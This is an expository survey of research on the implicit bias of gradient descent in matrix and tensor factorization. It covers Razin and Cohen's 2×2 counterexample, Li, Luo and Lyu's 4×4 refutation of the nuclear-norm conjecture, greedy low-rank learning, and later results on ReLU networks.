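Razin and Cohen proved the rival conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* with a four-entry matrix. Three entries are known, and the matrices that fit them come closer to rank 1 as the fourth entry grows. For about half of all random starts, gradient flow on a factorization of depth 2 or more can fit the known entries only by taking the fourth toward infinity, so every norm of the matrix grows without bound. This result is stronger than the conjecture because a single problem rules out every norm.

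### Small norms and low rank pull in opposite directions

The task is to complete the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown. Its determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every x. A 2 × 2 matrix with a nonzero determinant has rank 2, so every completion has rank 2.

Some fits are nevertheless very close to rank 1. Replacing the 0 with 1/x would make the determinant zero, and 1/x approaches 0 as x grows. The singular values of a fit are (√(x² + 4) + |x|)/2 and (√(x² + 4) − |x|)/2. Their product is always 1, so one shrinks as the other grows.

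| Unknown entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The smaller singular value is also the Frobenius distance from the fit to the nearest rank-1 matrix. Since this distance goes to zero as x grows, Razin and Cohen say that the set of fits has an "infimal rank" of 1, even though none of the fits has rank 1.

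The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, and so are the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and all the Schatten quasi-norms. Some other norms have their minimum elsewhere, but no norm can stay small while x grows. To see this, write the fit as xE + J, where E has a single 1 in the top left corner and J has 1s in the two off-diagonal positions. The triangle inequality gives

‖xE + J‖ ≥ |x|·‖E‖ − ‖J‖.

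Since ‖E‖ is positive, the right side goes to infinity with |x|. A quasi-norm satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor c, so ‖A + B‖ ≤ c(‖A‖ + ‖B‖). This divides the first term of the earlier bound by c, and the bound still goes to infinity.

A training algorithm that minimized any norm would therefore keep x bounded, whereas one that approached the lowest possible rank would have to send x to infinity.

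### The determinant keeps its sign

Let W be the product of the factors during training, with entries w₁₁, w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂, and let ℓ be the loss, half the sum of the squared errors on the three known entries. The proof uses Arora and colleagues' growth law for gradient flow from a balanced start, in which the speed of a singular value σ at depth N contains the factor σ^(2 − 2/N). At depth 2 or more the exponent is at least 1, so a small singular value shrinks at a rate at most proportional to its size. It therefore decays at most exponentially and cannot reach zero in finite time. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant never reaches zero and, because it changes continuously, cannot change sign.

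Every perfect fit has determinant −1. If the determinant is positive at the start, W can approach the known entries but can never match all three. While it approaches them, the unknown entry has to grow. A positive determinant means

w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁.

No single error can exceed √(2ℓ). Once ℓ is below ½, both off-diagonal entries are therefore at least 1 − √(2ℓ), while w₂₂ is at most √(2ℓ) in absolute value. It follows that

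|w₁₁| > (1 − √(2ℓ))² / √(2ℓ).

The bound is 0.99²/0.01, or about 98, at ℓ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, and about 998 at ℓ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the loss by 100 therefore multiplies the bound on the unknown entry by about 10. The argument does not depend on how small the starting weights were.

Depth is essential because at depth 1 a singular value can pass through zero. Gradient flow on W itself leaves w₁₁ at its starting value, since the loss does not depend on it, and moves the other three entries to their targets. The determinant therefore ends at −1 whatever its initial sign.

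### The theorem for all norms and depths

Razin and Cohen turn the bound on one entry into a theorem about the whole matrix. It assumes gradient flow, a balanced start with a positive determinant, and any depth of at least 2. For every norm or quasi-norm there are then positive constants a and b such that, throughout training,

‖W‖ ≥ a/√ℓ − b.

For the nuclear norm, their formulas give a = 1/√2 and b = 8. At a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the nuclear norm is therefore at least 992, although a perfect fit with a nuclear norm of 2 exists. The same theorem bounds the effective rank above by about 1 + 10√ℓ and the distance from the nearest rank-1 matrix by about 4.2√ℓ. At the same loss, these bounds are about 1.007 and 0.003. If the loss goes to zero, every norm and quasi-norm goes to infinity while the effective rank goes to 1.

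If the entries of a random square matrix are independent and each has a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, the determinant is positive with probability exactly 1/2. Multiplying one row by −1 reverses the sign of the determinant without changing the matrix's distribution, so both signs are equally likely. The same is true of a product of independent random factors if it is true of at least one factor. Multiplying the initial matrix by a positive α leaves the sign unchanged, so a smaller initialization does not make a positive determinant less likely.

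The theorem gives no bound for the other half of the starts, and some of them lead to the smallest nuclear norm. For example, if W starts at αJ, which has determinant −α², and the start is balanced, gradient flow only rescales the matrix until it reaches J, the fit with x = 0. The start αI has a positive determinant, so training from it cannot end at any fit.

### Does the loss actually reach zero?

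The theorem relates the norms to the loss, so it implies unbounded norms only if training drives the loss to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that this happens for depth 2 with the initialization W = αI, where α is between 0 and 1. For other depths and initializations, they relied on experiments.

In the proved case W stays symmetric, and we can write its rows as (a, b) and (b, c). Gradient flow on the factors becomes

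da/dt = 2b(1 − b),

db/dt = (a + c)(1 − b) − bc,

dc/dt = 2b(1 − b) − 2c².

These equations imply that the determinant D = ac − b² satisfies dD/dt = −2cD. It shrinks but stays positive, as the general argument requires. After the start, b always lies between 0 and 1, so the unknown entry a keeps growing. It cannot level off at a finite value, because a, b and c can all stop changing only at a perfect fit, where the determinant is negative.

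Late in training, W is close to the rank-1 matrix with rows (a, 1) and (1, 1/a). The loss ℓ is then about 1/(2a²), so a is about 100 when ℓ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, barely above the general lower bound of 98. The gap 1 − b is about 1/a², so a grows at a rate of about 2/a², which makes it roughly (6t)^(1/3). It reaches 100 at t ≈ 170,000 and 1,000 at t ≈ 170 million. An experiment of ordinary length would show only a moderately large entry that is still rising.

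### When the known zero is slightly off

To cover observed values other than exactly 0, Razin and Cohen replaced the 0 with a number ε and allowed the off-diagonal entries to be any nonzero numbers z and z′. The determinant at the start must now have the same sign as zz′, which again has probability one half. If ε is 0, every norm still goes to infinity, whatever the values of z and z′. If ε is not 0, the lower bound on the norm is finite and grows in proportion to |zz′|/|ε|.

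The case z = z′ = 1 with ε positive shows how the two hypotheses can lead to different values of x. The determinant of a fit is xε − 1. If the determinant starts positive and training reaches a perfect fit, x must be at least 1/ε. At x = 1/ε the fit has rank 1. For ε up to 1, the smallest nuclear norm is 2, at x = ε.

| Known entry ε | x at the smallest nuclear norm | Smallest nuclear norm | Smallest x that training can reach | Nuclear norm there |
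|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 100.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | None | Infinite |

At ε = 1, the fit with the lowest rank also has the smallest nuclear norm, so both hypotheses predict the same fit. As ε falls, the lowest-rank fit and the smallest-norm fit gradually diverge, and at ε = 0.01 training ends at a fit whose nuclear norm is at least fifty times the smallest possible.

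The perturbed problem also answers the objection that the original works only because its solution grows to infinity. For any given norm, if ε is small enough, training reaches a finite solution whose norm exceeds the minimum by as much as we like. But how small ε must be depends on the norm, so these finite examples rule out norms one at a time, and only the problem with ε = 0 makes every norm grow to infinity at once.

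The same result holds wherever the unknown entry is, but the sign condition on the starting determinant reverses if the entry lies off the diagonal. The construction also extends to larger matrices.

The 2017 conjecture, as worded, assumes a limit that fits the data, so none of this necessarily contradicts it.

### Experiments with finite steps

Razin and Cohen ran gradient descent on the original problem at several depths, from random starting points with a positive determinant. They made some starting points exactly balanced and generated others by drawing each factor independently, as is usual in practice, which gives only approximate balance. At each depth, they repeated the runs with smaller steps and smaller starting weights until further reductions made no noticeable difference.

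The absolute value of the unknown entry rose as the loss fell, as the theorem predicts. At first all the runs followed the same curve of unknown entry against loss. They then left it at different points, and from there the entry grew less for a given fall in the loss. Greater depth, balanced starts, smaller steps and smaller starting weights all made the entry grow more. The largest change came between depth 2 and depth 3. Similar experiments with larger matrices, other known values and other positions for the unknown entry also supported the theory.

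Razin and Cohen left explaining this pattern to future work. The depth-2 equations suggest one reason the step size matters. When a is large, gradient flow corrects an error in b at a rate of about a, so once a exceeds roughly 2/η, each step of size η overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent can follow the flow only until the unknown entry is near 200. This limit does not explain the effect of depth. The theorem's lower bound is the same at every depth, so the difference between depths 2 and 3 must come from something the bound does not capture, such as how training responds to imperfect balance.

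### Rank as the alternative

Razin and Cohen proposed that minimizing rank may describe the implicit bias more usefully than minimizing a norm. Their theorem covers only norms and quasi-norms, so it does not rule out describing the bias by some other function of the matrix. Rank is neither a norm nor a quasi-norm, because doubling a matrix doubles every norm and quasi-norm but leaves its rank and effective rank unchanged.

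They interpreted the growth law as a local search for low rank. They did not claim that gradient descent always finds the lowest rank, and it does not do so in Arora and colleagues' 3 × 3 example.

A preference for low rank is also not always good for prediction. Any matrix with the known entries of the 2 × 2 problem has rank 2 and a finite entry in the unknown position. If training starts from a matrix with positive determinant and drives the loss to zero, the error on this entry grows without limit.

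Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, compare the growing matrix with the power method, a standard algorithm that finds the main eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The vector may grow without limit, but its direction settles on the eigenvector. Similarly, W divided by its norm approaches a rank-1 matrix in the 2 × 2 problem. The maximum-margin theorems also describe weights that grow forever in a converging direction. A classifier's predictions depend only on that direction, but here the predictions are the entries of W, so the growth changes them.

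Hou and colleagues note that theories of this low-rank bias often assume that the weights stay bounded, which is false in the 2 × 2 problem. They tested a factorization that limits the size of the outer factors and puts a trainable diagonal matrix between them. Given 900 entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3, this factorization reached rank exactly 3 for every step size and starting norm they tried. The ordinary factorization reached only approximately low rank, and got closer when the starting norm was smaller.

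### From matrices to tensors

Razin and Cohen also studied tensors, to see whether the rank description might apply beyond linear networks. A tensor is an array with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. A three-index tensor has rank 1 if its entry at position (i, j, k) is a product uᵢvⱼwₖ. The rank of any tensor is the smallest number of rank-1 tensors that add up to it, which for two indices is the ordinary matrix rank.

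They trained a sum of R such products by gradient descent on some of a tensor's entries, with R large enough to express any tensor of that size. This model is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer that takes the indices as inputs. Each of the R hidden units looks up one trained number per index and multiplies these numbers, and the output is the sum over the hidden units. The multiplication makes the network nonlinear.

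The main experiments used two hidden tensors of rank 1, one 8 × 8 × 8 (512 entries) and the other 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 (4,096 entries). For comparison, Razin and Cohen filled every unknown entry with zero, which is what gradient descent on the entries themselves does if it starts at zero. From small random starting values, gradient descent on the factors tended to produce tensors of low rank, and it reconstructed the hidden tensor accurately when enough entries were known. Both effects were stronger when the starting values were smaller. Experiments with hidden tensors of higher rank gave similar results.

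This was evidence that a preference for low rank can occur in at least one kind of nonlinear network. However, that network multiplies its hidden values instead of applying ReLUs, and in 2020 there was no proof that it prefers low rank. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, were concerned that the theory focused mainly on matrix factorization. Razin later gave theoretical support for the tensor result, which he describes in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, and other researchers later tested the rank description for matrices.

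## 2020–2021: a direct counterexample and greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu contradicted the 2017 conjecture as Gunasekar and colleagues had worded it. They gave a 4 × 4 problem in which gradient flow approaches a finite positive semidefinite matrix whose nuclear norm is far above the minimum. Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 problem had shown that no norm describes matrix factorization in general, but it did not contradict the conjecture as worded. Li, Luo and Lyu proposed instead that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows greedy low-rank learning, an algorithm that raises the rank by one whenever the current rank cannot fit the data.

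### Why the 2 × 2 problem does not contradict the conjecture

The conjecture applies to positive semidefinite matrices when the full-rank starting point is scaled toward zero and the resulting limit exists and fits the data. In the original 2 × 2 problem, every completion has determinant −1, so none is positive semidefinite and the conjecture does not apply.

In the perturbed problem, the matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, ε) with ε > 0. It is positive semidefinite only if xε ≥ 1. Under this constraint, its trace, x + ε, is smallest at x = 1/ε, where the rank is 1. The lowest-rank positive semidefinite completion is therefore also the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The completions with nuclear norm 2 in the earlier comparison all have a negative eigenvalue when ε < 1, so the conjecture excludes them.

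Gunasekar and colleagues said that their conjecture would also apply indirectly to products UVᵀ, because UVᵀ is a block of the larger positive semidefinite matrix formed by stacking U on V and multiplying the result by its transpose. But Razin and Cohen assumed a balanced start, which makes V equal to U times a rotation or reflection. The larger 4 × 4 matrix therefore starts with rank at most 2, while the conjecture requires full rank.

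### The 4 × 4 problem

Li and colleagues chose a constant R above 1 and a symmetric matrix with these rows, where question marks stand for unknown entries:

(?, ?, 1, R)

(?, ?, R, ?)

(1, R, ?, ?)

(R, ?, ?, ?)

The top right block is the perturbed 2 × 2 problem with ε = 1/R, multiplied by R and with its rows and columns in reverse order. Placing it inside a positive semidefinite matrix makes the conjecture apply to it.

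A positive semidefinite matrix M satisfies zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Taking z = (1, 0, 0, −1) gives m₁₁ + m₄₄ ≥ 2R, and z = (0, 1, −1, 0) gives m₂₂ + m₃₃ ≥ 2R. Every completion therefore has a trace of at least 4R. Exactly one completion attains this bound, and it has rank 2, with R on the main diagonal and the antidiagonal and 1 everywhere else.

A rank-1 completion has the form uuᵀ with u₁u₃ = 1, u₁u₄ = R and u₂u₃ = R. These equations give u₃ = 1/u₁, u₄ = R/u₁ and u₂ = Ru₁, so the trace is

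(1 + R²)(u₁² + 1/u₁²) ≥ 2R² + 2.

Equality holds for u = (1, R, 1, R) and its negative, which give the same matrix.

| R | Smallest trace of any completion | Smallest trace of a rank-1 completion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 202 |
| 100 | 400 | 20,002 |

Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from αX₀, for any full-rank X₀, ends at this rank-1 matrix in the limit α → 0. The limit is finite and fits the data, so every premise of the conjecture holds. But the limit's nuclear norm exceeds the minimum by 2(R − 1)², so the conjecture is false for every R above 1.

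The three problems compare with the conjecture's wording as follows:

| Problem | Does a positive semidefinite completion exist? | Which matrix has the smallest nuclear norm among them? | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, ε = 0 | No | None | No |
| 2 × 2, ε above 0 | Yes | The one with rank 1 | No |
| 4 × 4 | Yes | One with rank 2 | Yes |

### Power iteration near zero

Let f be the loss as a function of the matrix X = UUᵀ. Gradient flow on U is dU/dt = −∇f(X)U, apart from a constant factor in the speed. While X is tiny, ∇f(X) is almost the same as ∇f(0). With Q = −∇f(0), the solution is then approximately

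U(t) = e^(tQ) U(0).

For matrix completion with squared error, Q contains the known entries, with zeros in the unknown positions. The part of U along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ grows like e^(μt), as in a continuous version of the power method. If the largest eigenvalue μ₁ is positive and exceeds all the others, its eigenvector eventually dominates U. A smaller initialization gives it more time to dominate before X becomes large enough to change the gradient.

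Li and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the first stage of training. Suppose μ₁ is positive and unique, and the initialization keeps a fixed share of its size along the leading eigenvector as it shrinks. Then, after a time shift to account for the initial wait, gradient flow approaches a single path of rank-1 matrices as α → 0, and this path is the same for every such initialization. If the loss is analytic, as squared error is, and the path stays bounded and leads to a perfect fit, gradient flow ends at the same fit.

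In the 4 × 4 problem, the leading eigenvector has the form (x, y, x, y), and the rank-1 flow keeps this form. It obeys

dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + y(R − xy),

dy/dt = x(R − xy).

These rates are both zero only at (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The flow cannot return to (0, 0), because the loss has already fallen below its value there. It also cannot diverge. The loss keeps xy bounded, so a very large y would force x between −1 and 1, where y² − x² falls because it changes at the rate 2x²(x² − 1). The flow must therefore end at (1, R) or (−1, −R), and both give the rank-1 completion with trace 2R² + 2.

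### How small the start has to be

The theorem also bounds the distance between gradient flow and the rank-1 path at a fixed time after the wait. The bound is a constant times the size of the starting matrix to the power

γ / (2μ₁ + γ), where γ = μ₁ − μ₂

and μ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of Q.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Suppose we use the power-iteration approximation until X has grown from size α to size r. The unwanted directions then have relative size about (α/r)^(γ/2μ₁), and the approximation has relative error about r. Setting the two equal gives r = α^(γ/(2μ₁ + γ)).

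In the 4 × 4 problem, μ₁ and μ₂ are (√(1 + 4R²) + 1)/2 and (√(1 + 4R²) − 1)/2, which differ by 1. For R = 100 they are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the exponent in the bound is 1/202. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore requires an initialization 10²⁰² times smaller.

This slowness is real, not just a weakness of the bound. For R = 100, the two leading eigenvectors of Q point almost exactly along (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which are also the eigenvectors of the smallest-trace completion. Starting from 10⁻²⁰ times the identity, power iteration barely separates them, so when X reaches ordinary size, its component along the second is still about 0.6 times its component along the first. The flow then ends at a matrix whose trace is within about 3 percent of 400.

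Even a much better separation would not be enough, because the rank-1 path to (1, 100) includes a long stretch where x² is above 1. There, the second direction in U grows relative to the first by a factor of about e^(R²/4), or e²⁵⁰⁰. Training would end near the rank-1 completion only if α were below roughly 10^(−200,000). The conjecture is therefore false in the limit for R = 100, although its nuclear-norm prediction is nearly right at any starting size an experiment would normally use.

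The difference is much easier to see for R = 2. Gradient flow started at 10⁻¹² times the identity ends with a trace of about 9.99, close to the rank-1 value of 10 and well above the minimum of 8.

### Learning one eigenvalue at a time

The 4 × 4 problem needs only one stage, because a rank-1 matrix fits the data. To see what happens when rank 1 is not enough, suppose every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix is known and its eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1. Only one matrix fits, so this case is about how training reaches that matrix, not which matrix it reaches. Gidel and colleagues analyzed this case in 2019, and Gissin and colleagues did so in 2020.

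If X starts at αI, it keeps the eigenvectors of the known matrix. For a target eigenvalue μ, the corresponding eigenvalue σ of X follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ),

with solution

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

While σ is small, it grows like αe^(2μt), so it reaches order 1 at a time of about log(1/α)/(2μ). For α = 10⁻⁶, this time is about 1.7 for μ = 4, 3.5 for μ = 2 and 6.9 for μ = 1.

| Time | Eigenvalue with target 4 | Eigenvalue with target 2 | Eigenvalue with target 1 |
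|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0.000007 |
| 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.022 | 0.00015 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

At time 2.5 the matrix is close to rank 1, and at time 5 it is close to rank 2. Squaring α doubles all three times but leaves the length of each rise almost unchanged, so the rises become shorter relative to the waits. Researchers call this stepwise increase in rank sequential or incremental learning. If two target eigenvalues are equal, they emerge together and the rank rises by two.

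*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow on Overparamerterized Matrix Factorization* (2025) proves that training passes close to the best approximation of each rank in turn from general small full-rank starts, not just multiples of the identity. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for two-layer linear networks. It finds that as the starting size shrinks, the time spent near each intermediate solution grows like the logarithm of the inverse starting size, while the time taken to move to the next solution does not grow.

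### The greedy algorithm

When some entries are unknown, the eigenvalues no longer evolve separately. Li and colleagues proposed that the same pattern holds anyway, with each new direction determined by the remaining error. Their greedy low-rank learning algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with X = 0 and rank 0.
2. Compute the largest eigenvalue of −∇f(X). If it is zero or negative, stop.
3. Otherwise, add one column to U. The new column is a tiny multiple of the eigenvector that belongs to this eigenvalue.
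4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it stops at a stationary point, then return to step 2.

The stopping rule is exact for a convex loss f. At a stationary point, no change within the current columns lowers the loss to first order. If −∇f(X) also has no positive eigenvalue, no new direction lowers it, and because f is convex, X is a global minimum over positive semidefinite matrices. If −∇f(X) has a positive eigenvalue λ, adding a rank-1 matrix of size ε along the corresponding eigenvector lowers f by about ελ.

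On the fully known matrix, the algorithm first reaches a rank-1 matrix with eigenvalue 4, then a rank-2 matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 2, and finally the whole matrix. On the 4 × 4 problem, it stops after one round at the rank-1 completion.

Step 4 distinguishes this algorithm from rank-one matrix pursuit, an earlier greedy method that leaves the rank-1 matrices it has added unchanged and adjusts only their coefficients. Greedy low-rank learning retrains every column, so the old directions can rotate when a new one is added.

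Neither method guarantees the lowest possible rank. If the rank-1 round stops at a local minimum that does not fit the data, the algorithm continues to rank 2 even if another rank-1 matrix would fit.

### What the later stages assume

Li and colleagues showed that for a convex loss and a square U, each intermediate solution is a strict saddle, meaning that moving in some direction lowers the loss to second order. Gradient flow from a random start may stay near a strict saddle for a long time, but it almost never converges to one.

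The theorem for later stages starts from a matrix X̄ that is a local minimum among matrices of rank at most r but not a global minimum. It assumes −∇f(X̄) has a unique largest eigenvalue. If gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to X̄ as α → 0, and a fixed share of its remaining distance to X̄ stays along that eigenvalue's eigenvector, it leaves along the path that the greedy algorithm takes at rank r + 1.

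Chaining these stages together requires three conditions that Li and colleagues expect to hold in typical problems but did not prove:

- Each round of the algorithm ends at a local minimum for its rank and does not get stuck at a saddle.
- At each of these points, the largest eigenvalue of −∇f is unique.
- Gradient flow arrives at each point with a large enough component in the direction in which it must leave.

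The last condition is the hardest to check from the starting weights. During the first stage, all the smaller directions of X change size and rotate, so a direction that was well represented at the start might be nearly absent by the time a later stage depends on it.

Of the two main results, only the refutation of the conjecture is fully proved, because it needs just the first stage. The equivalence between gradient flow and greedy low-rank learning is proved for the first stage, but for problems that need several stages it depends on the three conditions.

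### Experiments on matrix completion

To test the equivalence over several stages, Li and colleagues generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31, and revealed about 30 percent of its entries. They ran the greedy algorithm, which took three rounds. They then compared its path with that of gradient descent, using 20 random starts at each of several starting sizes. The distance between the paths shrank toward zero as the starting size fell. Gradient descent also passed near the same intermediate solutions of rank 1 and rank 2.

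The two largest eigenvalues of −∇f(0) in this problem are 6.23 and 5.41, which gives an exponent of about 1/16. The initialization must therefore be about 10¹⁶ times smaller to reduce the first-stage error bound tenfold. This requirement is far less extreme than in the 4 × 4 problem with R = 100, but still demanding.

The algorithm also computes the limiting path with less computation. Li and colleagues took a matrix from a first-stage run started at size 10⁻⁴⁸ as a reference. At starting sizes from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵, runs that started exactly along the leading eigenvector came orders of magnitude closer to the reference than runs from random full-rank starts of the same size. A rank-1 start has no unwanted directions that take time to become negligible.

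They also tested reconstruction with only about 25 percent of the entries revealed. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the hidden matrix fully, while nuclear-norm minimization, rank-one matrix pursuit and gradient descent from a moderately small initialization did worse. The hidden matrix had low rank by design, so the test favours methods that look for low rank. Still, the results show that the greedy solution and the smallest-nuclear-norm solution can differ in ordinary random problems, not only in specially constructed ones.

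### Why depth makes the effect easier to see

Li and colleagues extended the first-stage theorem to factorizations with three or more factors, starting from X = αI. The extension requires the largest eigenvalue of −∇f(0) to be positive, unique, and at least as large as the absolute value of any negative eigenvalue. Then, at a fixed time after the initial wait, every eigenvalue of X except the leading one is at most a constant times α.

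At depth 2, they can be much larger. In the fully known example, the eigenvalue with target μ₂ has grown to about α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁) by the time the leading eigenvalue emerges. The table compares depths for the targets 4 and 2 with α = 10⁻⁶.

| Depth | Time when the leading eigenvalue emerges | Size of the next eigenvalue at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 25 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 125 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

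Deeper factorizations therefore stay much closer to rank 1 but take longer to get there. As α shrinks, the time grows like log(1/α) at depth 2, α^(−1/3) at depth 3 and α^(−1/2) at depth 4.

The gap between depth 2 and greater depths widens when the eigenvalues are close together. For the 20 × 20 problem, the exponent 1 − μ₂/μ₁ is about 0.13. By this estimate, an initialization of size 10⁻³ leaves an unwanted part of size 0.4 at depth 2, so the matrix is hardly close to rank 1. At depth 3 or more, the unwanted part remains proportional to the initialization size.

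Each further stage at depth 2 should raise the unwanted part to another power below 1. Li and colleagues conjectured that in deeper factorizations each stage only multiplies it by a constant, and they proved this for the first stage. Consistent with this, factorizations of depth 3 and 4 in their experiments reached nearly low-rank solutions from starts around 10⁻³, while depth 2 needed far smaller starts. This may explain why Arora and colleagues had earlier found that reducing the start still changed the results at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4.

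If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/L as the depth L (the number of factors) grows, the path of the product matrix converges to a fixed limit. In simulations, the paths differed clearly between depths 1, 2 and 4 but hardly at all from depth 16 upward.

### Proofs of the full sequence since 2021

Later work has proved the whole sequence of stages in several special cases. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) reviews these results. In 2023, Jin and colleagues proved every stage for matrix sensing, up to the recovery of the hidden matrix. Their proof assumes the restricted isometry property, so it confirms the sequence of ranks but does not cover problems like the 4 × 4 one, where the matrix with the lowest rank is not the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

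Pesme and Flammarion settled the two-layer diagonal case in 2023 with a procedure that gives the order and timing of the stages. For each coefficient, it adds up the slope of the loss over time, where time is ordinary training time divided by log(1/α). When the total reaches 1 or −1, the coefficient becomes active. The procedure then minimizes the loss over the active coefficients without letting any of them change sign. An active coefficient can return to zero in this step, so the number of nonzero coefficients can fall as well as rise.

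In 2021, Jacot and colleagues proved the escape from zero for linear networks with more layers and conjectured the later stages. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues proposed a more general greedy procedure. Inactive neurons first turn toward directions that would reduce the remaining error. When one becomes large enough, all the active neurons train together until the loss stops falling. For two-layer linear networks, this procedure is identical to greedy low-rank learning.

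Kunin and colleagues used it to predict the level and timing of every drop in the loss when a two-layer linear network learns a linear map from random inputs. Their simulations matched the predictions well, including when the inputs were correlated in a way that earlier formulas did not cover. They state the prediction as a conjecture and say that proving in general that gradient flow follows their procedure is an open problem.

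Yarotsky and colleagues proved the full sequence for tensors with three or more indices that are sums of rank-1 tensors with mutually perpendicular factors. Training learns these rank-1 tensors one at a time, but unlike in the matrix case, the order depends on the random initialization even as its size goes to zero.

A simplified calculation shows why. In a matrix problem, a small component z with target strength λ grows roughly as dz/dt = λz, so it emerges at a time of about log(1/z₀)/λ, where z₀ is its starting value. In a tensor problem with three indices and three equal factors, the equation becomes dz/dt = λz², and the time is about 1/(λz₀). Suppose one component has strength 1 and starts at 3s, while another has strength 2 and starts at s. In the matrix problem, the stronger component emerges first whenever s is below 1/9. In the tensor problem, the times are 1/(3s) and 1/(2s), so the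 weaker component always emerges first, however small s is.

Factorizations of a matrix into three or more factors have the same kind of growth near zero. Li and colleagues' theorem for deep factorizations covers only initializations at a multiple of the identity, and this growth is one reason to be cautious about extending it to random initializations. For depth 2, where the order does not depend on such details, the review by Yarotsky and colleagues lists no proof of the later stages for arbitrary measurements.

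## 2021–2026: attempts to replace the nuclear norm

After Li, Luo and Lyu refuted the conjecture, rank became the main alternative to the nuclear norm. A preference for low rank describes training well in many matrix problems, but gradient flow does not have this preference in some of the smallest ReLU networks. For a single ReLU neuron, no fixed function of the weights describes exactly which of the perfect fits training reaches. Several later results therefore specify the data for which each description holds.

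### Small ReLU networks that do not reach low rank

Greedy low-rank learning is about the rank of the matrix that a linear network computes. A ReLU network has no such matrix, so Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied the ranks of its weight matrices instead. They trained the network V·ReLU(Wx), where W and V are 2 × 2 matrices, on two examples with squared error. The inputs are unit vectors more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart, and the targets are unit vectors that do not lie on the same line through the origin.

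Every perfect fit needs a V of rank 2, because the two targets are independent, but W needs only rank 1. Its two neurons can point in opposite directions so that each is active on one input, and V can map each neuron's output to the right target. Timor and colleagues proved that if the starting weights are small enough and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, W ends up with rank 2, not rank 1.

For example, take the inputs x₁ = (0.87, 0.5) and x₂ = (−0.87, 0.5), which are 120 degrees apart, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the first neuron starts active only on x₁ and the second only on x₂. The gradient for the first neuron is then a multiple of x₁, so its weights move along x₁. Because the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, this movement keeps the neuron inactive on x₂. The second neuron moves along x₂ in the same way. From a vanishingly small start, gradient flow ends with x₁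 and x₂ as the rows of W, so W has rank 2. A rank-1 W could fit the data only if its rows were 180 degrees apart, and the best such fit has larger weights, with a total squared norm of 4.62 compared with 4 for the fit that gradient flow reaches.

W is not even close to rank 1. Its stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, is 1.33 in the example, and only rank-1 matrices have a stable rank of 1. Timor and colleagues proved that, for each dataset, there is at least a fixed probability that the two rows of W end up with comparable lengths and clearly different directions. For inputs 120 degrees apart, this probability is at least 2/9, the chance that each neuron starts out active on just one input, different from the other neuron's.

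They also ran 288 trials with inputs just over 90 degrees apart. Only 79 reached a negligible loss, but in all 79, W had a stable rank well above 1. The theorem does not cover inputs less than 90 degrees apart, so two inputs in random directions meet its condition only half the time.

### Deep networks and tensors

Timor and colleagues also proved that deep ReLU networks have nearly low-rank weights if training reaches the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Suppose a two-layer network with one output fits the data, and each layer's Frobenius norm is at most 4. Then in the smallest-norm network with k layers that fits the data, the ratio of spectral norm to Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least 4^(−2/k). A ratio of 1 means that a matrix has rank 1. The bound is 0.76 for 10 layers and 0.93 for 40. The theorem assumes that the targets are nonnegative and that some input of length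 at most 1 has a target of at least 1.

The proof adds layers of width one to the two-layer network. If we shrink the original layers and use the new ones to scale the output back up, every layer of a deep enough network can have a norm close to 1. But the network must turn an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1, so the layers' largest singular values must average at least 1. In the smallest-norm network, the largest singular value of a typical layer therefore accounts for almost all of its norm.

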